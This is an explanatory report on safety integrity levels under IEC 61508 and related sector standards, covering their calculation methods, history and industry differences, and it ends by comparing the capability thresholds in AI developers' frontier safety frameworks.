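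The tolerable frequency is explicit throughout the calculation. In one of Foord and colleagues' cases, a burning leak from a pipeline could kill up to 50 people if nothing cut off the supply. The analysts estimated that the fire would escalate once in 430 years without isolation. They allowed for a one in ten chance of ignition and a one in six chance that the jet of flame pointed in a dangerous direction, which gave about one disaster in 26,000 years. The limit for an accident of that size was one in 100,000 years, but the analysts used a stricter target of one in ten million. The isolation function therefore needed a risk reduction factor of 385, which is SIL 2. One automatic valve could not achieve this, but adding a separate manual valve as a backup would make it achievable.

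A reader who disagrees with any of these numbers can change it and recalculate. If the target were the limit of one in 100,000 years, for example, the required factor would be about 4, which is below SIL 1.

### Where a risk graph hides the tolerable risk

A risk graph is a quicker method, in which the analyst follows branches on a chart to reach a SIL. It first appeared in a German standard, DIN V 19250, and engineers initially used it for machinery. The analyst chooses a category for each of four factors:

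- C, the consequences, from a minor injury to several deaths
- F, how much of the time people are in the danger zone
- P, whether they could avoid the harm
- W, how often the hazardous event would occur without the new safety function

The first three choices determine the row and the fourth determines the column. The cell where they meet contains a SIL, a note that no special protection is needed, or a warning that one safety function will not be enough.

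The chart does not ask the analyst for a tolerable frequency, because whoever calibrated it has already built one into the cells. Lundteigen and Rausand explain the calculation. For each cell, the calibrator takes the tolerable frequency for that category of consequences and divides it by the values assigned to the other factors:

PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (F × P × W)

Lundteigen and Rausand work through one cell in the most severe category, for which their hypothetical company tolerates less than one accident in a million years. People are always in the danger zone and cannot escape, so F and P are both 1. The event occurs up to 0.1 times a year. The PFD must therefore be below 0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001, which is stricter than SIL 4 requires, and the cell is marked with a warning that a single function is not enough.

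The same cell would contain SIL 4 if the company tolerated ten times as many accidents, and SIL 3 if it tolerated a hundred times as many. The analyst would see the same branches and category names in all three cases. Two companies could therefore use charts that look alike and both report SIL 3 while accepting very different risks. Lundteigen and Rausand caution that the default charts in the standards may not match the criteria of a particular company or regulator.

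A properly calibrated graph should agree with the direct calculation. For the gas plant's vessel, with F and P both set to 1, the cell would require a PFD of 0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002, or SIL 3. The analyst would then subtract one level for the relief valve and get SIL 2, as before.

Risk graphs are less precise. Foord and colleagues note that if each of five quantities can vary by a factor of ten within its category, the result can vary by a factor of 100,000. To be safe, calibrators assume the worst value in every category. IEC calls this very conservative, since few real situations have the worst value in every category. *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* adds that the definitions in the German standard are highly subjective and can lead to inconsistent results and higher SILs than necessary.

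The main advantage of risk graphs is speed. Foord and colleagues' teams assessed about 25 functions a day with risk graphs and about five with LOPA. At those rates, the 300 functions on the gas platform would take 12 days with risk graphs or 60 with LOPA. The consultants recommend screening a large plant with a risk graph, then using LOPA to reassess any function rated SIL 2 or higher. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) also describes risk graphs as useful for a first pass, but notes that many companies still rely on them alone.

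A full quantitative risk assessment is at the other extreme. Specialists draw diagrams of every combination of failures that could lead to the accident. This can handle complicated systems and reveal dependencies that a LOPA table misses, but it is slow, and Foord and colleagues warn that its precision "may be an illusion", particularly for human behaviour. Both this method and a numerical LOPA rely on good failure data, which are hard to find because many industries have not maintained their databases.

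IEC's 1997 draft includes a simple matrix for hazards whose frequency nobody can quantify. The analyst rates the severity and likelihood of the event in words, counts the independent safeguards and reads the SIL from the matrix, which assumes that each safeguard reduces the risk tenfold. The analyst doesn't need a frequency estimate, but whoever assigned a SIL to each box still had to decide how much risk to accept.

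### Random and systematic failures

After deriving the requirement, engineers have to show that the equipment meets it. The IEC divides failures into random and systematic. Random failures come from chance or wear in the hardware, such as a valve that corrodes and sticks. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software, and recur whenever the same conditions arise.

Engineers can calculate the PFD due to random failures from failure rates and testing schedules. A valve that normally stays open may be stuck for months before anyone notices. If failures are equally likely at any time, a fault will on average have been present for half the interval between tests. This gives an approximate formula:

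PFD = test interval ÷ (2 × average time to failure)

Suppose the vessel's shutdown function fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. If the plant tests it every year, its PFD is 1 ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.01, five times the target of 0.002. To meet the target, the plant would have to test it about every ten weeks. Foord and colleagues say that three to six months is often the shortest practical interval, so the plant would probably need more reliable equipment or a second valve. If the two valves failed independently, the chance that both were stuck would be far lower than the chance that one was.

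Duplication does little against systematic failures. If a programmer enters the wrong pressure limit, the shutdown will fail every time the pressure passes the correct limit, and a second computer with the same program will fail too. Testing the function more often won't help if the tests use the same wrong limit.

IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It instead prescribes ways to avoid and control mistakes, based on industrial experience, and requires more rigorous development and checking for higher SILs. IEC allows a company that meets all the requirements for a SIL to claim that the safety function achieves the target PFD or failure rate.

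A claim that the shutdown has a PFD of 0.002 therefore rests on a calculation from failure data for the valve and, for the software, on evidence that the developers followed the prescribed methods. That evidence does not by itself show that the methods deliver the claimed reliability.

### What a SIL is not

A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a whole plant or a single device. A safety function usually needs a sensor, a computer and a valve to work together. Manufacturers may describe a product as "SIL 3", but by IEC's definition this means only that the product can support functions up to that level, so a shutdown function that connects a SIL 3 computer to an unreliable valve does not reach SIL 3.

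A SIL reflects how much one function must reduce the risk that remains after the other safeguards are taken into account, not how dangerous the hazard is. The pipeline fire that could kill 50 people and the broken rotor, for which the analysts assumed fewer than five deaths, both led to SIL 2. A very hazardous plant with many independent safeguards may need only SIL 1 functions, while a less hazardous plant that relies on one automatic shutdown may need SIL 3.

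Finally, a SIL is not a measured reliability of software, so nobody has to run a SIL 2 program through thousands of emergencies and count its failures. The third edition clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its parts achieve. Systematic capability is a measure of confidence that the parts' developers have kept mistakes under control.

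The 2025 draft of the third edition also limits the use of these methods for artificial intelligence. It divides AI software into three technology classes. The standard applies to Class I, and to Class II with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not cover Class III software, but it allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs it.

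## How one functional safety standard came to serve many industries

In the 1980s, several industries were giving protective functions to computers, and there was no agreed way to show that the computers were reliable enough. National bodies wrote their own rules, which the IEC then drew on for a single standard, IEC 61508, published between 1998 and 2000. The standard set how reliable a protective function must be to achieve a given reduction in risk, but left each country and industry to decide how much risk to tolerate.

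### Computers in protective systems

Protective systems of the 1960s mostly used relays, which are electrically operated switches. Solid-state electronics began to replace relays in the 1970s, and programmable controllers followed in the 1980s, according to a history by the certification company exida. Refineries and chemical plants used computers for ordinary control for years before they used them for safety. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) reports that these plants had until recently relied on mechanical devices and relay circuits for protection, such as those that stop a storage tank from overfilling.

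An engineer can list every way a simple relay circuit might fail. In a guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a switch that cuts the power to a motor. A computer that does the same job can fail in far more ways, and nobody can test it with every combination of inputs. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) adds that microprocessors of the same type may behave differently from batch to batch. Ron Bell, an engineer at the UK regulator HSE, wrote this article while IEC 61508 was still a draft.

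Companies adopted computers anyway, because they saved money over the life of a plant and could do things that relays could not, such as testing critical components automatically and often. According to Bell, in the early years companies planned the change poorly, specified inadequate safety requirements and did not properly check their documents against what was actually in the plant.

HSE analysed 34 control system incidents and found that in 60% of them the fault was there before the system entered service. Brazendale, also of HSE, suggests that inadequate specification was the root cause of most control system failures, though he cautions that 34 incidents are too few to be statistically significant. A poor specification is as dangerous in a factory as in a refinery, so the same guidance could help both.

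### National rules

In 1981 HSE issued a booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry*, and in 1987 it published fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems. Brazendale recounts that feedback on the guidelines showed demand for a standard that any industry could use. The guidelines also left out maintenance of the safety control system, as the consultant Clive de Salis points out in Process Engineering's *Safety standards*.

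In Germany, engineers had guidelines on plant safety from the 1960s, which required companies to assign responsibilities, set limit values and test for faults. DIN V 19250, the standard that introduced the risk graph, followed in 1989 and sorted risks into eight requirement classes. Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023), an account from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, matches these classes to the later SILs:

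| German requirement class | SIL | Harm, in the company's description |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Minor damage to plant and property |
| 4 | 2 | Major damage to plant, injuries |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | Injuries, some deaths |
| 7 | 4 | Disaster with many deaths and severe pollution |

Classes 1 and 8 have no SIL in this list. The last column is simplified, because severity is only one input to a SIL.

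A second German document, DIN V VDE 0801, covered the safety computers themselves. exida calls it perhaps the first functional safety standard and says people in Germany considered it law. But Brazendale notes that it was still a draft in 1995, when the German inspection organisation TÜV was already certifying safety controllers against it.

In the United States, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published guidelines for chemical plants, and the Instrument Society of America (ISA) wrote a standard for the process industries, S84.01. Wolters Kluwer (2017) dates the ISA standard to 1996, while Easton (2024), in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*, dates it to 1995. Brazendale saw the ISA standard when it was near completion and found that it aligned closely with the international draft but put less emphasis on safety management.

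Many companies also had their own design rules. In exida's example, any function whose failure could seriously injure or kill someone needed a safety-rated controller and three transmitters, at least two of which had to agree. exida calls this rule conservative and says it sometimes led to over-design and higher cost. Such a rule prescribes equipment for a given hazard, much as AI frameworks prescribe safeguards for a given capability. The engineer does not calculate how much risk reduction the plant needs.

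### From draft to third edition

According to a biography of Bell published by Phaedsys, he chaired the IEC task group that assessed whether an international standard for safety-critical computers was viable, then chaired one of the two working groups that developed it. The British government backed the effort. In 1990, a minister told Parliament that several departments were coordinating work on such standards nationally and internationally (Hansard, *Safety critical software*).

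*Overview of Draft IEC International Standard* (Bell and Smith, 1991) presented a draft of the standard to a fire safety conference in Aberdeen in February 1991. The paper was a joint work of HSE and a Californian company, B-H-F (Triplex). Its full title mentions only programmable systems. By 1995 the draft, then numbered IEC 1508, also covered electrical and electronic systems, so engineers could apply one method to a protective system that mixed relays with computers.

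The 1995 draft had the four SILs, but it measured continuously operating functions in dangerous failures per year. The final standard uses dangerous failures per hour, which is why its figures look so small.

IEC published four of the seven parts in 1998, including the general requirements and the software requirements. The hardware requirements and two parts of guidance followed in 2000. The second edition of Part 1 came out on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). According to exida, that edition has firmer requirements for staff competence and some calculations.

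The third edition has taken much longer. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported in early October 2022 that IEC had released a draft for comment, and predicted that some of it would make people "very unhappy". IEC put a revised draft to a vote between February and May 2025, and registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026. Voting on the new edition has now closed. If it appears in early 2027 as expected, it will come nearly 17 years after the second.

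Most of this history comes from people who helped write the standard or who sell related products and services. Bell (2017), in *Safety critical systems*, calls his account of the period essentially personal and does not offer it as authoritative for every sector.

### One general standard, many sector standards

IEC gave IEC 61508 the status of a "basic safety publication", so IEC technical committees, each of which writes standards for a particular field, must use Parts 1 to 4 "wherever practicable" when their own standards involve electronic safety systems. Two rulebooks for standards writers, IEC Guide 104 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, set out the details. According to IEC's *SC 65A*, the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 normally deals with industrial process control, but it also has a "horizontal" role in functional safety, where its work serves other committees too. When the subcommittee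 circulated the 2025 draft, it listed 21 interested committees.

Some engineers read the duty more strictly. *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood* quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Ladkin argued that all other safety-related standards must be consistent with IEC 61508. IEC's own wording is less strict because it includes the qualifier "wherever practicable" and places the duty on IEC's committees, so standards bodies outside IEC have no such obligation.

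By 1995, 13 countries, including China, Japan, Germany and the United States, were working on a version for the process industries. Its terms of reference required it to conform to the general standard, which was still unfinished. It became IEC 61511 in 2003, and was followed by IEC 62061 for machinery in 2005 and ISO 26262 for cars in 2011.

A sector standard can use its industry's vocabulary and drop requirements that the industry's established practice makes unnecessary. It usually leaves the detailed design of components to IEC 61508. For example, the maker of a pressure sensor would follow IEC 61508 to design the sensor and show which SIL it can support. A chemical plant would follow IEC 61511 to work out which SIL it needs, and could then buy the sensor without studying IEC 61508.

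IEC 61508 does not specify how much risk is tolerable. Brazendale explains that the drafters left this out because it was a legal issue. Bell's article lists what should inform the decision, including the law, the regulator's guidelines, industry standards, expert advice and discussions with the parties involved. The drafters also let companies express risk in words or with a measure they already had, such as the fatal accident rate common at major hazard sites.

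In the earlier example, the gas plant's automatic shutdown needed a PFD of 0.002, or SIL 2, because the tolerable frequency of a dangerous overpressure was once in 50,000 years. If a second country tolerated it only once in 500,000 years, the shutdown there would need a PFD of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. Despite this tenfold difference in tolerable risk, both countries could use the same tables, and a manufacturer whose components support SIL 3 could sell them in both.

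This probably made agreement easier, since no country had to accept another's view of tolerable risk, although Brazendale does not give that as a reason. It also limits what a common scale achieves, because two plants with SIL 2 shutdown systems can pose very different risks to their neighbours. An AI tier built the same way would make developers' safeguards comparable, but the remaining risk would be equal only if the developers also agreed on a target and faced similar threats.

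### Why so many industries adopted it

The shared technology is the best documented cause, but it cannot be the only one. Easton names incidents with computer control systems as the catalyst for the standards, and Bell and Brazendale gave much the same explanation during the drafting. Aerospace and military applications used computers too, yet *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) set them apart when it described the standard as emerging in many industrial sectors. IEC's 2004 guide includes fly-by-wire aircraft controls among its examples of systems that fit the standard's definition.

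Regulators helped to create the standard: HSE wrote one of its main predecessors and supplied the chair of a working group. They also stayed involved in work on the sector standards. Reliable Plant's *Functional safety comes of age with IEC 61511 revision* describes a discussion of the process-industry standard in which HSE experts joined the committee's chairman and specialists from Shell, DuPont and the equipment supplier Emerson.

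It is less certain how far regulators then pushed companies to adopt the standard. HSE expects companies to start from established good practice, and its own staff helped to write the standard, which makes it an obvious reference. Companies therefore had good reason to follow it, but this is an inference from how HSE works. Legal pressure was weaker in the European Union. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Gofore adds that companies still use it widely.

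A supplier that sells one device to several industries has an interest in a single standard. IEC's 2004 guide lists savings for such suppliers among the standard's aims, and B-H-F (Triplex) contributed to the 1991 paper, so at least one company was interested early on. Pepperl+Fuchs now offers about 750 safety devices, and Gofore reports that manufacturers can reuse compliant components across sectors. These sources document the intention and the later market, but they do not measure the savings or show that suppliers' demands persuaded any particular industry to adopt the standard.

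The timing also suggests that the market did more to spread IEC 61508 than to create it. Pepperl+Fuchs says that no certified products existed when the standard appeared. The company first assessed suitable devices it already sold, and only later designed new ones to the standard.

Certifiers have a longer record, because TÜV was approving controllers against the German draft years before IEC 61508 existed. IEC does not certify products itself, so independent bodies do. exida dates the growth of third-party certification under IEC 61508 to the 2000s and says it appealed to buyers because they no longer had to analyse how a product might fail, as the certifier had already done so. Suppliers such as MTL sold certified products with the data engineers needed for their calculations. Certification probably made the standard easier to adopt, but exida sells certificates, so it is not a neutral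 source on how much.

There is less evidence for the popular explanation that major accidents led to the standard. Pepperl+Fuchs traces IEC 61508 to the Seveso disaster of 10 July 1976, when a reaction at a chemical plant north of Milan ran out of control. The plant had no automatic cooling or warning system, and highly toxic dioxin escaped through a safety valve. It contaminated 1,800 hectares, and about 200 people developed a severe skin disease. The one clear consequence the company cites is a 1980 German ordinance on hazardous incidents, which made operators document their safety equipment more systematically.

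The step from there to an international standard 18 years later is much harder to support. Seveso lacked automatic protection, whereas the main concern behind IEC 61508 was automatic protection that did not work. The disaster may have contributed indirectly by increasing demand for protective systems in general. Accidents after the standard was published can only have affected its adoption and revision. *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008), an article on Bell's work, opens with the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, where an overfill switch failed and a tank overflowed. That fire was in December 2005, five years after the complete standard became available.

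The standard was built on probabilities, but the industries had little common failure data for the equipment that worried them most. exida reports that engineers established failure rates for hardware components in the 1990s. According to Brazendale's account of the draft, the drafters divided components into type A, which had predictable failure modes and good data, and type B, such as microprocessors, which lacked both. Type B designs had to meet stricter rules. At SIL 3, for example, a type B system whose components could not detect most of their own faults had to keep working with two faults present, while a type A system had to survive only one.

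The draft also restricted the use of shared data. A designer could claim SIL 3 or 4 only if the components had a long record in comparable systems and relevant, accurate failure data existed for them. Brazendale states that "generic data is not adequate". The useful records were often private. Pepperl+Fuchs, for example, checked the failure rates it had calculated for existing products against its own statistics on returned devices.

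Bell explains that no method of quantifying software reliability had won wide acceptance. Prescribing how developers should work let industries agree without first collecting the missing data, but it meant relying on experts' judgement. EEJournal (2017) reports widespread concern about existing standards at a meeting of safety specialists, most with more than 25 years' experience. One speaker called most standards an "unverified hypothesis", and another said they often represent a consensus among experts but are not based on evidence.

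## Where industries kept their own levels

IEC 61508 spread to many industries, but several others kept their own levels or built new ones. Industries can agree on a scale, so that a label such as SIL 2 stands for the same reliability everywhere. They can agree on a method, so that two engineers who study the same hazard should arrive at the same level. They can also agree on what rate of failures or accidents to accept. IEC 61508 supplied a scale and a choice of methods, and left each country and industry to decide what rate to accept.

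### Cars

ISO 26262, the car standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, the most demanding. Hazards below level A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The engineer rates each hazardous event on three factors:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries likely to kill)
- exposure, from E1 to E4, which is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous
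- controllability, from C1 to C3, which is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm

For the most severe injuries, S3, the factors combine as follows:

| Exposure | C1: at least 99% of drivers cope | C2: 90% to 99% cope | C3: fewer than 90% cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very rare | QM | QM | A |
| E2: under 1% of driving time | QM | A | B |
| E3: 1% to 10% | A | B | C |
| E4: over 10% | B | C | D |

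Suppose a fault could switch off both headlights at night on an unlit road. The car might leave the road and kill someone, so the severity is S3. If such driving takes up 5% of driving time, the exposure is E3. If 95% of drivers could brake safely to a stop, the controllability is C2, and the result is ASIL B. An engineer who thought that only 85% of drivers could stop safely would assign ASIL C.

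The method resembles a risk graph without its fourth factor, the frequency of the hazardous event. The engineer does not estimate how often the headlights would fail, because the level sets a limit on how often they may fail.

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts" and gives no tolerable accident rate. It does set targets for dangerous random hardware failures: fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C. For ASIL B, the 10⁻⁷ target is only recommended. Companies may instead derive a target from field data on similar, trusted designs. According to the standard, the figures have no absolute significance and are meant for comparing new designs with existing ones.

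Anyone can still work backwards from the targets to an accident rate. At ASIL D, the car may be in the dangerous situation all the time and no driver may be able to cope, so 10⁻⁸ failures an hour could mean 10⁻⁸ serious accidents an hour. Ten million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would have up to 30 such accidents a year from a single hazard. For the headlights, the highest values in the E3 and C2 categories give 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour. That is a tenth of the ASIL D figure for equally severe injuries, a difference that would not arise if the levels were derived from one tolerable accident rate.

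These targets do not cover systematic failures, such as those in software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that random failure rates cannot measure the safety of software, and that the problem is worse for AI.

Cars also differ from the industrial plants that shaped IEC 61508. A car at speed often has no safe state it can switch to immediately, and the last safeguard is usually a driver whom the carmaker did not select or train.

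### Aircraft

Aviation had its own levels before IEC 61508 existed. In 1992 the American standards body RTCA issued DO-178B, guidance on aircraft software with five levels from A to E. Engineers now use the same letters for the development assurance levels of whole aircraft functions. The level depends on how severe the effect of a failure would be. The table also gives European guidance's limits on how often each kind of failure condition may occur.

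| Effect of the failure | Level | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 10⁻³ |
| No effect on safety | E | None |

The definition of severity includes the crew's ability to cope, but exposure and controllability are not separate factors here. Engineers can get some credit for using independent parts. Under industry guidance from 2010, for example, two independent items at level B can sometimes replace one at level A.

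The two right-hand columns are separate requirements. DO-178B warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, so nobody may claim that level A software fails once in a billion hours. Level A instead requires more thorough work. Tests must run every statement in the program at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

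Aviation had little to gain from switching to SILs. Regulators already approved every aircraft type before it carried passengers and had derived their one-in-a-billion limit from accident records. A new scale would have disrupted approvals that manufacturers and foreign authorities understood.

### The failed merger in machinery

Two standards set levels for the same factory machines. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PLs) from a to e, and IEC 62061, the machinery version of IEC 61508, uses SILs. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) match the two sets of levels by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. They work at the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, which has long taken part in the standards committees.

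| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

IEC 62061 leaves out SIL 4 because machinery does not pose risks that would need it.

To find the required PL, a designer asks whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the operator is in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every 15 minutes) or for long periods, and whether the operator could still avoid the accident. On a paper-cutting guillotine, an operator may reach under the blade for every stack and have no time to pull back, which leads to PL e.

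The two standards differ more in how a designer shows that a control system meets its level. ISO 13849 grew out of a 1996 European standard that sorted control systems into Categories by their structure, such as whether they still worked after a single fault. ISO 13849 kept the Categories and added failure probabilities. IEC 62061 started from the probabilities and did not build particular structures into its method. ISO 13849 also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls, while IEC 62061 covered only electrical and electronic ones when Hauke and colleagues wrote.

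IEC's *Strategic Business Plan* (2015) for its machinery committee says that the publication of IEC 61508 created an "urgent need" for a machinery version, which became IEC 62061. ISO had extended the scope of its own standard, and the committee called the resulting overlap unfortunate. In 2010 the two organisations published joint guidance explaining that the methods differed but could achieve a comparable reduction in risk.

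IEC proposed a full merger in 2011, and work on the joint standard, ISO/IEC 17305, began the next year. Of the 715 people the organisers surveyed, 90% used ISO 13849-1, the main part of the ISO standard. According to Hauke and colleagues, the working group wanted a standard that was simple to apply, kept existing methods and remained compatible with both predecessors. The experts argued heatedly, and the project fell at least two years behind schedule. ISO/TC 199, the ISO committee for machinery safety, abandoned the project in October 2015.

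Jones, in *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years*, explains that the committee "simply could not reconcile the differences" by its deadline. Jones was the convener for IEC 62061 and worked for Rockwell Automation, which sells industrial controls. Jones also wrote Rockwell Automation's *Unified Safety Standard IEC/ISO 17305 Is Cancelled*, which gives lack of time as the reason for the cancellation. The project may have failed before the formal decision. On 25 September, Robinson (2015) already referred to its "collapse" in *Changes in machinery functional safety standard ISO 13849-1:2015*, though IEC's plan from the same month still gave 2017 as the target date.

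The two sets of levels already lined up by failure rate, so agreeing on a shared scale was not the main obstacle. Jones does not name the differences that the committee failed to resolve, but the working group's aims suggest the difficulty. Combining both methods in one standard would hardly have been simpler than keeping two standards, and dropping either method would have forced the people who used it to change. Most users already knew one of the standards, and European law did not push them to give it up, because a manufacturer could follow either ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 to show that a machine met the legal requirements.

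The committees have reused some of the merger work but still revise their standards separately. According to Pilz's *Functional safety*, a new edition of IEC 62061 dates from March 2021, and the merger discussions prompted changes to both standards. IEC's *Safety of machinery* shows that its committee put a further draft to a vote in 2025. Voting on a new draft of the second part of ISO 13849 closed in May 2026, according to IBF Solutions. DIN's *Safety of machinery* describes additional guidance for users of either standard, which does not replace the standards themselves.

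Engineers may have to work with more than one safety standard when they combine equipment. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety When Linking a Machine to a Process* (2016) gives the example of an agitator, or stirring machine, in a tank. Its maker should follow one of the machinery standards, but the agitator may have to work with a plant safety system designed to the process-industry standard. The plant may also create safety requirements the maker could not have anticipated.

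### Railways and a common number

European railways went further towards a common number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets two design targets for electrical and electronic systems:

- A failure that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, typically affecting many people, may occur no more than once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
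- A failure that could lead directly to an accident with at least one death, typically affecting very few people, may occur no more than once in ten million operating hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

A company does not have to reduce the risk further if it shows that a function meets the target, that it has controlled systematic failures, and that it has recorded the conditions for safe use.

Railways also use SILs. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) lists the same hourly bands as IEC 61508. On those bands, the stricter target is at the most demanding end of SIL 4, and the other is at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The paper cites the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking, which stops trains from taking conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and train door management is SIL 3.

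The Commission allows a less demanding target when an accident also requires a safeguard outside the system to fail. Suppose a function's failure could cause a catastrophe only if a separate warning system failed too, and the warning fails once in a hundred times it is needed. The function could then fail once in ten million hours, since 10⁻⁷ per hour × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This calculation is valid only if the two fail independently.

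Jovicic (2017) explains the European Union Agency for Railways' reasoning in *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems*. The targets exist mainly so that one country will accept another's risk assessment of a technical system. A country cannot require more demanding targets for this recognition unless it needs a stricter national rule to maintain its existing safety level. Jovicic writes that the targets correspond to current railway safety levels and are similar to those of civil aviation.

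The agency thought railways were too complex and varied for a single criterion to cover the whole system. When the Commission renamed "risk acceptance criteria" as "harmonised design targets", it likewise wanted to distinguish the risk of technical systems from operational risk and from the railway's total risk.

The Commission lets a company choose whether to follow an established code of practice, compare its system with a similar existing one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The targets apply when the company estimates the risk explicitly and in numbers, but they do not cover purely mechanical parts, such as axles.

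Even this limited agreement took nearly five years. The Commission asked the agency for additional criteria in October 2010, but its 2013 regulation kept only the existing one, because checking that new criteria would maintain current safety took much longer than expected. The less demanding target came in 2015.

A common numerical target also has not ended repeated approvals. EIM's *Cost of Non Standardisation* (2026) argues that incompatible systems still make European railways go through redundant authorisations. EIM represents the companies that manage railway infrastructure, so it has an interest in lower costs. Still, design targets for individual functions could not have made incompatible equipment work together.

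### Defence and medical devices

The UK Ministry of Defence stopped prescribing SILs in December 2004, when it published Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56. Issue 2, from December 1996, had contained rules for assigning them. Issue 3 instead required a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Contractors still had to show that risks were tolerable and ALARP, and they could use SILs in the argument, but a SIL alone was no longer sufficient.

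This suited a ministry that buys aircraft, ships and software from suppliers who follow different civil standards. Each supplier could present evidence in the form its own industry used. But reviewers have to judge every argument on its merits and cannot compare two products by their labels.

Medical device makers use another scale, set out in IEC 62304, published in 2006. It sorts software into classes A, B and C, according to whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or serious injury or death. The original edition required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail, so they did not need a failure rate to choose a class. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, leaves each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

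### What kept the levels apart

The best documented reason some industries kept their own levels is that they already had working approval systems. Aircraft makers and machine builders could get products to market under rules that regulators accepted, so a common scale offered them less than it offered an industry with no settled rules for safety computers. Railways also had approval systems, but they adopted common targets because suppliers wanted one country's approval to count in another.

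The divisions were harder to remove because different committees owned the standards. IEC's rules do not bind ISO, and ISO/IEC 17305 needed the support of both organisations. ISO also divides the work among its own committees. It says the remit of ISO/TC 199 excludes product safety standards that other committees explicitly cover. *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry*, for example, is a draft third edition of a separate ISO standard for the control systems of farm vehicles.

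Some differences have technical reasons. A driver may be able to brake after a fault, and a guillotine operator may be able to pull a hand away, but an airline passenger can do neither. A single method for all three would have to include factors that some industries don't need. These differences can justify separate methods, but they don't explain why machinery has two sets of labels for the same failure rates.

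Liability may help explain why ISO 26262 has hardware targets but no accident rate, although the standard does not give that reason. If a carmaker published a figure of 30 tolerable accidents a year, a victim's lawyers could quote it in court. HSE and the aviation authorities have published tolerable death or accident rates, but they are regulators and do not sell the products. The companies whose engineers help write industry standards have more to lose from publishing such a rate.

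The railway targets avoid much of this difficulty because they limit how often a function fails, not how many passengers may die. They also cover only failures whose rates engineers can calculate, and companies that meet them get easier approval abroad. The Commission still could not turn them into a risk limit for the whole railway.

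## What current AI capability tiers specify and what they leave open

Developers have rewritten their frameworks several times since 2023. Anthropic put version 3.4 of its policy into effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. All three companies still start from what a model can do. Some of their thresholds now contain numbers, but these mostly describe the model or the harm it might cause, and seldom the likelihood of that harm.

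### Triggers and safeguards

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new one. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

Anthropic lists four thresholds. For each, it gives its own plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others do not.

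The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* explains how the company sets its Critical Capability Levels. The company first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Each level comes with an approach to mitigation and a recommended level of security, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

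| Threshold | Trigger | Safeguard | Severity | Wording on likelihood or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better | "Catastrophic" | Filters at least as robust as the company's first ones |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Model could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment tests | "Catastrophic" | AI "unlikely" to cause catastrophe by itself (industry recommendation) |
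| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help for novices making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | High-standard security, and misuse safeguards before release | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
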